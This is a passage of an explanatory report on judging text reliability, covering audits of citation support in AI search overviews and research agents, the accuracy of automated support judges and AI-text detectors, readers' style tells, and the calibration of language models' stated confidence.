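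Xu and colleagues didn't try to get past paywalls or collect pages from social media or video sites, so their program couldn't read some cited pages. Other pages had changed before the program read them. Only 48% of claims in the study's climate category counted as supported, mainly because people had searched for the weather. Google had reported the forecast at the time of the search, but the cited page showed a newer one when the program read it.

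Reading only part of a page also makes a checker reject citations that the page supports. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* that cutting each source off at a fixed length makes the share of unsupported citations look several times larger. They checked the whole text by moving a window along it, which takes more computing.

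### Claims in Google's AI Overviews

Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026 and gave each claim in the resulting overviews one of five labels.

| Label | What the cited pages contain | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | A direct statement of the claim | 84.6% |
| Vague | Support in broader or less exact terms | 4.4% |
| Omitted | Nothing about the claim | 7.0% |
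| Incorrect | A contradiction of the claim | 2.7% |
| Ambiguous | Pages that contradict each other | 1.4% |

The last three labels count as unsupported and together cover 11.0% of the claims. For example, the claim that *Good Grief*, Dan Levy's first film as a director, came out in 2024 is ambiguous because one cited page gave 2024 and another gave 2023.

The true share is probably lower. Of the unsupported claims, 5,658 were in overviews that cited at least one social media or video page, which the program hadn't read. If those pages supported every one of these claims, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%. Xu and colleagues treat this as a lower bound, but the share could be lower still, because some of the remaining failures come from pages that changed, such as weather forecasts. But the program may also have passed some unsupported claims. If 2% of the claims it labelled clear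 or vague lacked support, the unsupported share would rise by 1.8 percentage points.

Xu and colleagues also scored the cited sites with Lin and colleagues' combined domain rating. The rating's correlation with claim support was only about 0.045, so citations to highly rated sites still need the support check.

### Reports by research agents

Onweller and colleagues had each of 14 models search the web and write reports with citations on 130 research questions. For each sentence and each page it cited, they checked whether the link opened, whether the page was on the same topic, and whether the facts in the sentence matched the page. They used a language model for the last two checks.

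| Model | Link works | Page on topic | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |

All 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had working links more than 94% of the time and pages on the right topic more than 80% of the time, but only 39% to 77% of their citations passed the third test, on the facts. The cheaper link and topic tests would have been little help to a filter. Practically all of GPT-5.4's links worked, so a link check would have caught almost none of the 52% of its citations that failed on the facts. The topic test flagged 6.3% of all its citations. Even if all of those also failed on the facts, the topic test would have caught only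 about one failure in eight.

These models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and stronger ones have come out since. The newer models may cite more accurately, but the table gives no reason to assume so, because Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both did worse than the versions before them.

The failure rates probably overstate the problem somewhat, because the test gave no credit for partial support, counted uncertain verdicts as failures, and compared sentences with one page at a time. Onweller and colleagues adjusted the automated judge after reviewing only 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand.

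They also varied the search limit for two of the models, from 2 to 150 tool calls (single uses of a tool such as web search).

| Most tool calls allowed | GPT-5.4: page supports the facts | Claude Opus 4.6: page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The fall was 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Opus, an average of 42, while links and topics stayed above 92% throughout. An agent that can make only two calls has few pages to cite, so the figures in the top row probably rest on few citations, and GPT-5.4's sudden drop at the end may be partly noise. But both models declined, which Onweller and colleagues attribute to information overload, where a model with more sources mixes up which source each fact came from.

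A study of how errors arise inside such systems fits that explanation. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined three open-source research systems in which some AI agents search and summarise, others write notes, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. They compared sentences by each agent with the material that agent had received. Agents that condensed one document at a time made mistakes in 1% to 15% of their sentences. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the agent that summarised all the results of a search together made mistakes in 62%.

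In AI-Q's final reports, 84.7% of the errors began with the orchestrator. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations, statements that nothing in its material supported. In the rest, the statement matched the material, but its citation was missing or incomplete, or the material itself had no citation. Telling the orchestrator to avoid uncited material and giving it raw excerpts instead of notes raised the share of claims with adequate citations by 5%.

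A claim that fails a support check may therefore only need a better citation. Goo and colleagues built a tool that looks for one. In one answer, a sentence about attacks that reveal leaks of sensitive data cited a passage that mentioned only training on sensitive data. The tool found another passage, about how models leak information, confirmed that it supported the sentence and moved the citation there. But such repairs were uncommon. When the cited passage truly didn't support a claim, usually none of the other passages did either.

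### Why the rates differ so much

Two more audits widen the range further. In *DeepTRACE*, Venkit, Laban and colleagues (2026) tested AI search engines and research agents, including versions of GPT-5, Perplexity, Copilot and Gemini, and found citation accuracy between 40% and 80%. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, tested how the free versions of four assistants answer news questions. Journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged 2,709 answers collected in May and June 2025 and found significant sourcing problems in 31% of them. The rate was 72% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity.

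| Study | What it counts | Who judged | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Single claims, against all the pages cited | A language model | 11.0%, perhaps 5.3% |
| Goo and colleagues | Sentences, against the cited passage | Five automated judges in turn | 3% to 18% |
| Venkit and colleagues | Citations | A language model | 20% to 60% |
| Onweller and colleagues (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models) | Sentences, against one cited page at a time | A language model | 23% to 61% |
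| EBU and BBC | Whole answers | Journalists | 31% |

The unit of counting alone can change a failure rate several-fold. Xu and colleagues found that 11.0% of claims lacked support, but 58% of overviews contained at least one such claim. If unsupported claims were distributed at random, about 78% of overviews with 13 claims would contain one. The actual figure is lower because unsupported claims cluster in some overviews.

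The studies also define failure differently. The EBU's category includes answers with no sources or with vague attributions, which were mainly Gemini's problem, so Gemini's 72% isn't the share of its claims that lacked support. Xu and colleagues counted vague support as support; otherwise, their unsupported share would be 15.4% instead of 11.0%. They also accepted support from any of the cited pages, which is more lenient than testing each citation separately.

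The results also depend on the questions asked. More than half of Xu and colleagues' searches were about sport, where the answer is often a date or score that some page states outright. Onweller and colleagues used research questions that require combining many sources. Venkit and colleagues included debate questions, which the systems often answered one-sidedly and with high confidence.

The strictness of the judge can change the result. Goo and colleagues ran five automated judges over the same answers, and the share marked unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%. A claim that "11% of AI citations are wrong" therefore means little unless we know which judge was used and what rules it applied.

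### How reliable the automated judges are

An automated judge of support is a model that receives a claim and a passage and returns a verdict. To test one, researchers have people label the same pairs. Simple agreement can flatter a judge, because most citations are fine. Two judges who each approve 90% of citations at random would agree 82% of the time. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

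kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the two judges in the example agreed on 90% of citations, their kappa would be only 0.44.

| Study | Sample | Judge against people | People against each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 100 verdicts | 98% agreement | kappa 0.94 |
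| *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), on clinical claims | 70 pairs | 89% and 91% | 91% |
| *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) | 102 claims, one annotator | 80% to 90%, depending on the judge | 88% on 49 claims |
| *Verified Misguidance* (2026), on AI search | 200 for each of five questions | kappa 0.79 to 0.88 | Krippendorff's alpha (a related measure) at least 0.81 |
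| Hirsch and colleagues | 50 sentences | 76%, kappa 0.62 | kappa 0.71 |

Judges thus often agree with people nearly as well as people agree with each other. Hirsch and colleagues found the lowest agreement, partly because their judge had to choose among six labels, including different kinds of citation mistake. When judges and people disagree, the judge tends to be stricter. In *Verifiable by Construction*, two annotators disagreed with the judge a total of 14 times, and the judge gave the lower rating every time. In the multimodal search audit, GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that the annotator considered supported.

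Several of these tests sampled claims based on the judge's own verdicts, for example 20 claims under each label, which makes it hard to tell how many unsupported claims the judge missed. The annotators for Xu and colleagues also compared each claim with the pages the model had matched to it, so they could have overlooked the same supporting page the model did.

Goo and colleagues used a better test for this purpose, 208 scientific claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a passage. In this test, a bad item is an unsupported claim.

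| Judge | Unsupported claims caught (sensitivity) | Supported claims wrongly flagged (false positive rate) | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B, a small specialised model | 54% | 10% | 5.4 |
| OpenScholar's built-in judge | 92% | 50% | 1.8 |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 54% | 1.7 |
| RAGAS, a widely used toolkit | 96% | 70% | 1.4 |
| DeBERTa-NLI, a model for logical inference | 97% | 75% | 1.3 |

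The stricter judges caught nearly all the unsupported claims but also flagged at least half of the supported ones, so their flags carried little information. The judges differed mostly in strictness. When Goo and colleagues adjusted three of them to catch the same share of unsupported claims, those three wrongly flagged similar numbers of supported ones.

The error rates can't carry over directly to AI answers. If DeBERTa-NLI wrongly flagged 75% of the supported claims in those answers, it would have called most of their citations unsupported. It flagged at most 18%. Sentences that a model writes with access to the source probably stay closer to its wording than the test claims did, which makes support easier to recognise.

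When Goo and colleagues gave three of the judges the same 300 cited sentences from real answers, the judges also flagged different ones. They agreed closely on which citations were sound, but when one judge flagged a citation, another called it supported 60% to 80% of the time. Deleting every sentence that one judge flags would therefore remove a rather arbitrary set.

Goo and colleagues suggest choosing the cut-off from human labels instead of trusting the judge's own. The judge scores each citation from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be supported. A tester collects *n* citations that people have labelled unsupported, sorts their scores from lowest to highest, and picks the score at position

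*k* = (*n* + 1) × (target share to catch), rounded up

With 99 examples and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 90th-lowest score, and the filter flags everything at or below it. This should catch at least 90% of unsupported citations on average, as long as new ones resemble the labelled ones. That holds even if the judge is poor, but a poor judge will flag more good citations.

The labelled examples paired answers with unrelated passages from the same paper, which are easy to reject. When the passage was on topic but didn't support the claim, a cut-off meant to catch 90% of unsupported claims caught only 37%. Real miscitations are usually of this harder kind, so anyone building a filter has to label examples from the claims the filter will check.

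### Quotations are easier to check

Direct quotations can largely be checked with a text search. If the exact words aren't on the cited page, the quotation fails, and no model has to judge anything. Journalists in the EBU and BBC study found significant problems with quotations in 12% of the 1,053 answers that contained them. Perplexity quoted a union leader saying that members could not "withstand drastic pay reductions", when the cited BBC article had her saying that they couldn't afford "savage pay cuts". A text search would have caught the change, although searches can also fail for harmless reasons such as translation or different punctuation.

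Asking a model to back each claim with a quotation, as *Verifiable by Construction* does for clinical claims, makes the claims easier to check. A program can confirm that the quotation is real, and the judge or reader then compares the claim with a sentence or two instead of a whole page. The quotation can still be irrelevant or lack context that changes its meaning. Hirsch and colleagues found such faults in 4% to 6% of the excerpts that two research systems had copied from documents.

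### Citations raise trust even when they are random

Readers often treat the presence of citations as evidence in itself. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) describes a live question-answering experiment in which people saw chatbot answers with no citations, one or five, some relevant and others random. People reported significantly more trust in answers with citations, even when the citations were random.

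Participants who checked the citations reported less trust. They may have lost trust because of what they found, but participants chose whether to check, and those who already doubted an answer were probably more likely to do so.

The number of sources is also a poor sign of support. Journalists at the Finnish broadcaster Yle called some references in the EBU study "ceremonial citations", which give an impression of thorough research but don't support the claims. When the Norwegian broadcaster NRK asked about deaths in the Myanmar earthquake, Perplexity listed 19 web addresses but referred to only three in its answer. In an answer for the Belgian broadcaster VRT about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, Perplexity cited nine VRT sources, including one about abolishing first-class train seats.

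Unsupported citations can also reduce trust in the publisher that the answer names, even though the publisher never made the claim. In a separate BBC survey, 42% of adults said they would trust an original news source less if an AI summary of its news contained errors.

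## Reading the style of the text

Checks on publishers and citations use information from outside the text, but many readers judge the text itself, looking for signs that a machine wrote it. A style tell is a feature of wording, punctuation or layout that people take as one of these signs, such as a run of dashes or the word "testament".

A reader who doubts a claim because it sounds AI-written is making two inferences, first that an AI wrote it and then that it is probably false. Either can be wrong, because some people write like chatbots and chatbots often write things that are true. A filter can also judge truth directly from style, on the theory that false claims are worded differently from true ones. The best detectors are now good at recognising unedited AI text, but there is much less evidence that AI-written claims are more likely to be false, or that false claims differ in style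 from true ones.

### Common tells and where they come from

Readers and editors who look for AI writing often mention these tells:

| Tell | Trouble with it |
|---|---|
| Em dashes | Some models use none, and some people use many |
| Stock words such as "testament", "crucial" and "vibrant" | Each model has its own favourites |
| Constructions such as "not only X, but Y" | People used them long before chatbots existed |
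| Bold words and bulleted lists in odd places | They mostly vanish if the user asks for plain prose |
| Flawless grammar | Copy editors and spellcheckers produce it too |
| A neutral tone, or a gushing one | Different groups of readers suspect opposite tones |

The em dash is the best-known tell, and Freeburg (2026) suggests in *The Last Fingerprint* that it comes from markdown, which formats plain text with symbols and appears in much of the text that models learn from, such as software documentation. Dashes in markdown mark list items and divide sections, so a model may learn to treat a dash as a boundary between ideas. Developers then train the model on the preferences of human raters, who tend to like well-organised writing. When a user asks for plain prose, the headings and lists disappear, but the em dash can survive because it is also ordinary punctuation.

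Freeburg had 12 models write 1,000-word essays on ten everyday topics. GPT-4.1 used 10.6 em dashes per 1,000 words, Claude Opus 4.6 used 9.1 and DeepSeek V3 used 7.0, while Meta's Llama models used none. Eight published essays by people averaged 3.2, ranging from 0.3 to 17.1. The rate therefore depends heavily on who made the model. The experiment is weaker evidence about the role of markdown, since it included no model trained without markdown. OpenAI has also adjusted how often ChatGPT uses em dashes in response to users' preferences, so an update can suddenly remove this sign of AI writing.

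### Counting features

Software can measure style more consistently than a reader can. For a study published in August 2026, Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, computed 14 simple features for about 5,000 human texts and 40,000 texts by eight openly available models. The texts were encyclopedia articles, how-to guides, scientific abstracts, Reddit answers and short stories. The features included sentence length, the share of punctuation and scores for readability. A program called a logistic regression gives each feature *x* a weight *b*, learned from labelled examples, and turns the sum into a probability:

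total = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + … + *b*₁₄*x*₁₄

probability that AI wrote the text = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))

On new texts, half of them written by humans, the program was right 91.7% of the time. The two features that mattered most across models and kinds of text were lexical diversity, which is high when a text rarely repeats its words, and entropy, which is high when a text spreads its word use evenly. The average AI text was two standard deviations above the human average on lexical diversity and one above on entropy.

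The program's accuracy was above 90% for seven of the eight models but 79.5% for GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI. In smaller tests on two commercial models, its accuracy was 82.1% for Gemini 3 Flash and 78.6% for GPT-5.4 mini. If the errors fell equally on human and AI texts, 91.7% accuracy would mean a likelihood ratio of about 11, and 78.6% a ratio of about 3.7. If AI wrote a tenth of the texts, then 55% of the flagged texts would be AI-written at the higher accuracy and 29% at the lower.

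Shan and colleagues also had three models edit 1,000 human texts under 31 instructions, such as fixing the grammar or making the text more concise. Editing did not simply make the human texts a little more like AI writing. It raised lexical diversity only slightly, and on average it lowered entropy, which had been higher in generated text than in human text. One of the three models did raise entropy. The clearest effect was a lower share of content words, which does little to distinguish fully generated text from human writing.

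AUC measures how well each method separates two kinds of text. It is the chance that a randomly chosen text of one kind scores higher than a randomly chosen text of the other, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The simple features separated human from AI-generated text with an AUC of 0.97, but human from AI-edited text with only 0.80. EditLens, a detector trained on edited text, reached 0.97 on the edited texts. So AI editing does leave traces, but a list of familiar signs of AI writing misses many of them.

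### Detectors trained on examples

A list of tells includes only the patterns people have noticed. Trained detectors instead learn from many human and AI texts which features distinguish the two.

Vishnyakov and Gaintseva (2026), in *SV-Detect*, show one way to do it. They feed each text into a language model and record the model's internal activity, which is a long list of numbers at each of its layers. They then subtract one average from another:

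direction = average activity for AI texts − average activity for human texts

A new text gets a score at each layer for how closely the model's activity on it points in that layer's direction, and a logistic regression combines the scores. The directions partly match known style cues but also capture differences that hand-picked features miss. Because a verdict depends on many numbers, it is hard to explain, and a student would find it harder to dispute than an accusation based on a word such as "testament".

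Many free detectors measure how predictable a text is to a language model and treat predictable text as AI-written. The commercial detector Pangram is instead a trained classifier. Emi and Spero (2024), who work for the company, describe training it on matched texts. For a human text, a language model writes a "mirror" on the same subject, so that the classifier can't just learn that AI writes about certain topics. They then look for human texts that the classifier wrongly flags and retrain it on those texts and their mirrors to reduce the false positive rate.

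### Independent tests of commercial detectors

AI-detection companies advertise almost perfect accuracy. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) lists 99.98% on AI-generated text for Pangram and 99.39% for GPTZero, both from the companies' own evaluations.

Outside tests mostly support AI-text detectors on unedited text. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared three commercial detectors and one open-source detector on about 2,000 human passages, including news, reviews and résumés, and on AI versions of those passages by four models. Jabarian and Imas suggest that users first decide what rate of false alarms they can tolerate, then set the detector to stay under it. With a limit of 0.5%, only Pangram kept its accuracy. GPTZero and Originality.ai wrongly flagged at most about 1% of longer human texts but struggled with very short ones,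 according to The Decoder. The open-source detector misclassified up to 78% of human texts, which matters because many teachers and readers will try free detectors first.

The research group Epoch AI tested the versions available in June 2026. It used 495 passages of about 500 words that well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists had published before 2022. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then wrote some passages from a short prompt and others imitating one of those authors after reading five samples.

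| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages wrongly flagged (of 495) | 0 | 0 | 19 (4%) |
| AI passages missed, short prompt (of 297) | 0 | 2 (1%) | 1 (under 1%) |
| AI passages missed, imitating an author (of 297) | 30 (10%) | 32 (11%) | 53 (18%) |

Sixteen of Originality.ai's 19 false alarms were on fiction. Imitation worked best in scientific writing, where each detector missed about a quarter of the passages or slightly more.

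With no false alarms in 495 passages, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, or somewhat higher because each author supplied five passages. Even at 0.6%, if the check catches 90% of AI texts and AI wrote 5% of all the texts, about 89% of the flagged texts would be AI-written. That is very good for a check that takes seconds, as long as the only question is who wrote the text.

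Real streams also contain text that people and AI wrote together, and detectors disagree more on such text. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compares two detectors on 1,000 newspaper articles, half of which Pangram had labelled AI-written. GPTZero labelled 108 of those 500 human-written. Nobody knows which detector was right about each of the 108, because the newspapers hadn't said how they wrote them.

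How a user reads the labels can matter as much as the choice of detector. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran the detectors on the essays of 7,462 applicants to an American master's program in public policy, who submitted five essays each. Those who applied from 2020 to 2022 had almost no chance to use ChatGPT, which came out one day before the 2022 deadline, so nearly every flag on their essays is a false alarm.

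| What counts as a flag | Essays wrongly flagged by Pangram | Applicants with at least one such essay |
|---|---|---|
| Only the label "AI" | 0.0% to 0.1% | 0.2% to 0.5% |
| "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4% to 2.8% | 6.3% to 11.9% |

An admissions office that treated "mixed" as proof of cheating would have accused about one in eight innocent applicants in the worst year. The rate for applicants is higher than the rate for essays because any of an applicant's five essays could be wrongly flagged.

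Light editing causes similar trouble. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) reports that Originality.ai flagged 88% of the human articles that Mistral or Gemma 3 had polished. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, by Wiki Education, a non-profit that teaches students to write for Wikipedia, is more reassuring about Pangram. It reports that the smallest corrections by the writing assistant Grammarly never set off a flag, although Grammarly's more advanced features did. Such results are hard to turn into rules, and *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) reaches that conclusion for peer review.

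### How well people do

Most people can't tell AI writing from human writing, as the studies of news fragments and articles described earlier also found. Jakesch and colleagues reported in 2023 that readers failed to recognise AI-written personal profiles, such as those on dating sites. The readers relied on plausible but misleading cues. For example, they took first-person pronouns and contractions as signs of a human author.

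People who often use language models for writing are better at recognizing AI text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, hired freelancers to read English articles, half from American publications and half written by AI under the same headlines. Four freelancers who rarely or never used language models for writing caught 57% of the AI articles but also flagged about 52% of the human ones, which is close to guessing. They still rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. Five who often used the models for writing caught 93% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 4% of the human ones.

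Over 300 articles, the majority vote of those five missed one AI article and flagged no human ones, whereas GPTZero missed 22 of the 150 AI articles. Pangram did about as well as the five experts. Individual experts were less reliable. One caught only 17% of the articles by o1-pro, a new model at the time, and none of those that the model had disguised to sound human. An expert who relied heavily on stock words did well on ChatGPT's articles but caught only 80% of Claude's and wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in the same batch. Each expert earned $2 per article, so a vote of five costs about $10, which is cheap for a disputed exam but far too expensive for a stream of thousands of posts.

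The beginners took any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI, and they expected people to write more correctly than AI. The frequent users knew which words the models overuse and that people make more grammatical mistakes than AI.

In the admissions study, five staff members fell between those groups. Their ratings of how likely each essay was to be AI-written had an AUC of 0.70 against GPTZero's verdicts. One gave nearly every essay the same rating. The staff also gave lower quality marks to essays they thought were very likely AI-written, and a link between suspicion and lower marks remained after Isley and colleagues adjusted for how good the essays were.

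Many people judge whether a text is AI-written without learning if they were right. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) collected the reasons people give for these judgements. It analysed 11,882 tags, about half with a stated reason, that Wikipedia editors had placed on pages they suspected of containing AI text, and surveyed 74 students in Vermont. It didn't test whether any of the suspicions were correct.

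People gave contradictory reasons for judging text to be AI-written. Some students cited flowery language and others plain language, and some pointed to grammatical errors and others to the lack of them. Students generally thought that AI writing was neutral and had no opinions, while Wikipedia editors complained that it was promotional and "too enthusiastic". Morgenstern and colleagues conclude that people often flag whatever seems out of place. Students expect a classmate to have feelings about the subject, and editors expect an encyclopedia to be neutral.

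The editors' reasons also became less informative. Between December 2025 and September 2026, the share that named a feature of the text fell from about 80% to under 20%. Most of the later reasons cited an outside page, usually the noticeboard where editors discuss suspected AI text. Three editors placed about 70% of the tags, so the counts partly reflect their habits. Even so, a link to a noticeboard gives the next editor nothing in the text to check, and it is easy to mistake for independent confirmation.

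### Errors against non-native writers

The best-known objection to detectors is that, as mentioned earlier, Liang and colleagues found in 2023 that public detectors wrongly flagged most essays by non-native English writers. Detectors that look for predictable wording are prone to this error because people writing in a second language tend to use common words and familiar phrases. Translation causes a similar problem. Morgenstern and colleagues describe another 2023 test, in which the accuracy of 14 detectors fell from 96% on human texts to 76% on human texts machine-translated into English.

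Isley and colleagues looked for the same bias in current commercial detectors and found none. GPTZero was no more likely to wrongly flag essays by international applicants, or by applicants who had taken an English-language test, than essays by others. It wrongly flagged so few of the early essays that a large bias is unlikely. But applicants to a competitive master's program probably write better English than most learners, and the result is not evidence about free tools. Before using a detector on beginners' essays, a school should test it on essays that similar students wrote before late 2022.

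### Whether AI authorship makes a claim less likely to be true

Wiki Education has the best evidence on what we can infer about an article once a detector has correctly identified it as AI-written. In the summer of 2025, it ran the detector Pangram on all 3,078 new Wikipedia articles that participants in its programs had written since 2022. Pangram flagged 178, none from before ChatGPT. About half of the staff then spent a month checking them by hand.

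Only 7% of the flagged articles had invented sources, but more than two-thirds failed verification, meaning they cited a real and relevant source for something it didn't contain. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence had this fault. Checking whether the sources existed would have caught few of these articles.

The staff did not report checking the other 2,900 articles in the same way, so the likelihood ratio is unknown. People also cite sources for things they don't say. Two made-up rates for the unflagged articles show how much depends on this:

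| If this share of unflagged articles also failed | Likelihood ratio of a flag |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 13 |
| 50% | about 2 |

Wiki Education's experience with new editors makes the lower failure rate more plausible, but confirming it would require checking a sample of unflagged articles. The flagged articles also date from mid-2025 or earlier, and newer chatbots may cite more accurately.

The audit of 111 million references found that fields whose abstracts show more signs of AI use also have more hallucinated citations. This is weak evidence that text with signs of AI use is less reliable. A filter still can't treat AI authorship as a fault in itself, since someone who drafts with a chatbot may check every source.

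### Whether style predicts falsehood

Researchers tried to detect fake news by its style well before chatbots. In 2018, Potthast and colleagues tested whether style could separate highly partisan news from mainstream news, and fake news from real. According to *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (Lai, 2026), their method scored an F1 of 0.78 on partisanship but only 0.46 on fake news. Partisan outlets share an angry way of writing whether or not a given story is true, and a fabricated story can copy the tone of a news agency. A filter trained on style is therefore likely to detect the kind of outlet rather than whether the story is true.

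Language models that judge news can have the same weakness. Lai asked four models to label genuine news articles as real or fake, without letting them search for evidence. DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2 wrongly called entertainment news fake more often than hard news such as politics and crime, by 10.1 and 8.8 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash showed no comparable gap. When Lai had the entertainment stories rewritten in a hard-news style, the verdicts changed little, so DeepSeek and GPT were probably reacting to the subject more than the wording. In some of the errors Lai examined, a model had treated claims about private life as impossible to verify. Lai also describes earlier fake-news detectors that confused AI authorship with falsehood, flagging real news as fake once a language model had paraphrased it.

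Good style used to be a modest sign of quality in science. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, published in *Science*, tested whether it still is. They collected 2.1 million preprints (papers that authors post before peer review) from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, dating from January 2018 to June 2024. To identify AI-assisted papers, they compared the words in each abstract with those in abstracts from before 2023 and in versions that GPT-3.5 had rewritten. They measured complexity by reversing the Flesch Reading Ease score, a standard formula:

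complexity = 1.015 × (words per sentence) + 84.6 × (syllables per word) − 206.835

Ten more words per sentence add about 10 points, and one extra syllable in every ten words adds about 8.5.

Kusumegi and colleagues then checked whether each preprint posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. Papers with more complex writing were more likely to have been accepted if they showed no signs of AI, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. The reversal appeared in all three archives, and again when they measured longer words, certain kinds of clause or promotional language instead. It also appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to the machine learning conference ICLR in 2024.

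Their explanation is that polished, complex prose used to take effort, and the authors who could write it tended to be careful in other ways. With a language model, it takes almost no effort. Researchers who started using AI also posted 36% more papers on arXiv, 53% more on bioRxiv and 60% more on SSRN than similar researchers who didn't, so editors have more papers to judge and can no longer use polished prose as a shortcut.

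The study doesn't show that AI made the research worse. Authors who turned to AI early may have differed from the rest, and acceptance by a journal is only a rough measure of quality. Reviewers may also have recognised the AI style and marked papers down for it, as the admissions staff seem to have done, which could explain some of the reversal even if the research was equally good. The detector also misses papers whose authors heavily edited the AI's text, so the "AI-assisted" papers are disproportionately those whose authors changed little, and those authors may have been careless about more than the prose.

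The complexity of the writing has become hard to use as a filter. A high score counts in favour of a paper if a person wrote it and against it if AI did, so the score is informative only after another check has established which of them wrote it. These results are also for models from 2023 and 2024, and newer models may write differently.

### When a tell is worth using

A flag for AI style is most useful for deciding what to check first. Wiki Education's review of flagged articles took half its staff about a month. At that pace, checking all 3,078 articles would have taken them about 17 months. The non-profit now runs Pangram on participants' edits as they make them. Its *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) says that a flag is not proof of AI use. If flagged text is already in a live article, staff remove it and ask the participant to quote the source passage that supports each claim. Anyone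 who can do so may restore the text, whether a person or AI wrote it.

This arrangement also makes false alarms less harmful. An innocent writer has to spend some time finding passages she has already read, but nobody accuses her of cheating. The organisation had to adjust what it sent to the detector, because Pangram wrongly flagged bibliographies and outlines, which contain little ordinary prose. The organisation also can't tell how much AI text Pangram misses, so unflagged text still needs some checking.

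Style stops being useful for sorting claims when nearly everyone uses AI. By 2025, GPTZero identified at least one essay as AI-written for 56% of applicants in the admissions study. Almost all security reports to curl now show signs of AI, including those that describe genuine flaws, so flagging AI style in them has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

The strongest signs are leftovers an attentive author would have removed, such as a chatbot's offer to expand on a section, a placeholder where a date should be, or formatting symbols that the website doesn't display properly. They show both that AI was used and that the person who submitted the text didn't read it closely. Someone who missed a stray sentence addressed to the user probably didn't open the cited sources either. Nobody seems to have measured how often such texts contain false claims, but a reader can reasonably send them back unread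 and ask the author to check them first. The absence of leftovers is no reason to trust a text, since an author can delete them in a few seconds.

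## Using the model's confidence and its agreement with itself

The checks so far work on a finished text. Someone who can also query a language model can ask how sure it is, read the probability it gave to its own words, repeat the question, try a different model, or record a model's internal activity. These checks are quick because they need no outside evidence. But they measure how confident and consistent a model is, and a model can confidently give the same wrong answer every time.

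### How well stated confidence tracks accuracy

A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 80% of the days when she gives an 80% chance of rain. Likewise, a language model is well calibrated if about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions. In one set, they guessed the age at which a person would die, knowing only the person's sex and a minimum age, and gave the probability that the guess was within 1 year. Their stated confidence averaged 34.2%, but the true probability, based on US life tables, was 9.6%. On easier tests of science and reading, the models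 were mostly underconfident. An answer given with 90% confidence is therefore less likely to be right when the question is hard, and a filter often can't measure how hard a question is.

Good calibration isn't enough for a filter either. A model that claimed 79% confidence in every answer would have matched its average accuracy in this test, but its confidence would not have helped anyone sort right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score takes both into account:

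Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the model's confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. A right answer at 90% confidence scores 0.01, and a wrong one scores 0.81. A model that guesses at random among four options and always reports 25% confidence averages 0.1875.

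ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. Nobody could work out the answers to 50 of these, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103, about the same as a volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Five models scored worse than 0.1875, so they would have done better on this measure by guessing and admitting it. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, although it was one of Google's newest models.

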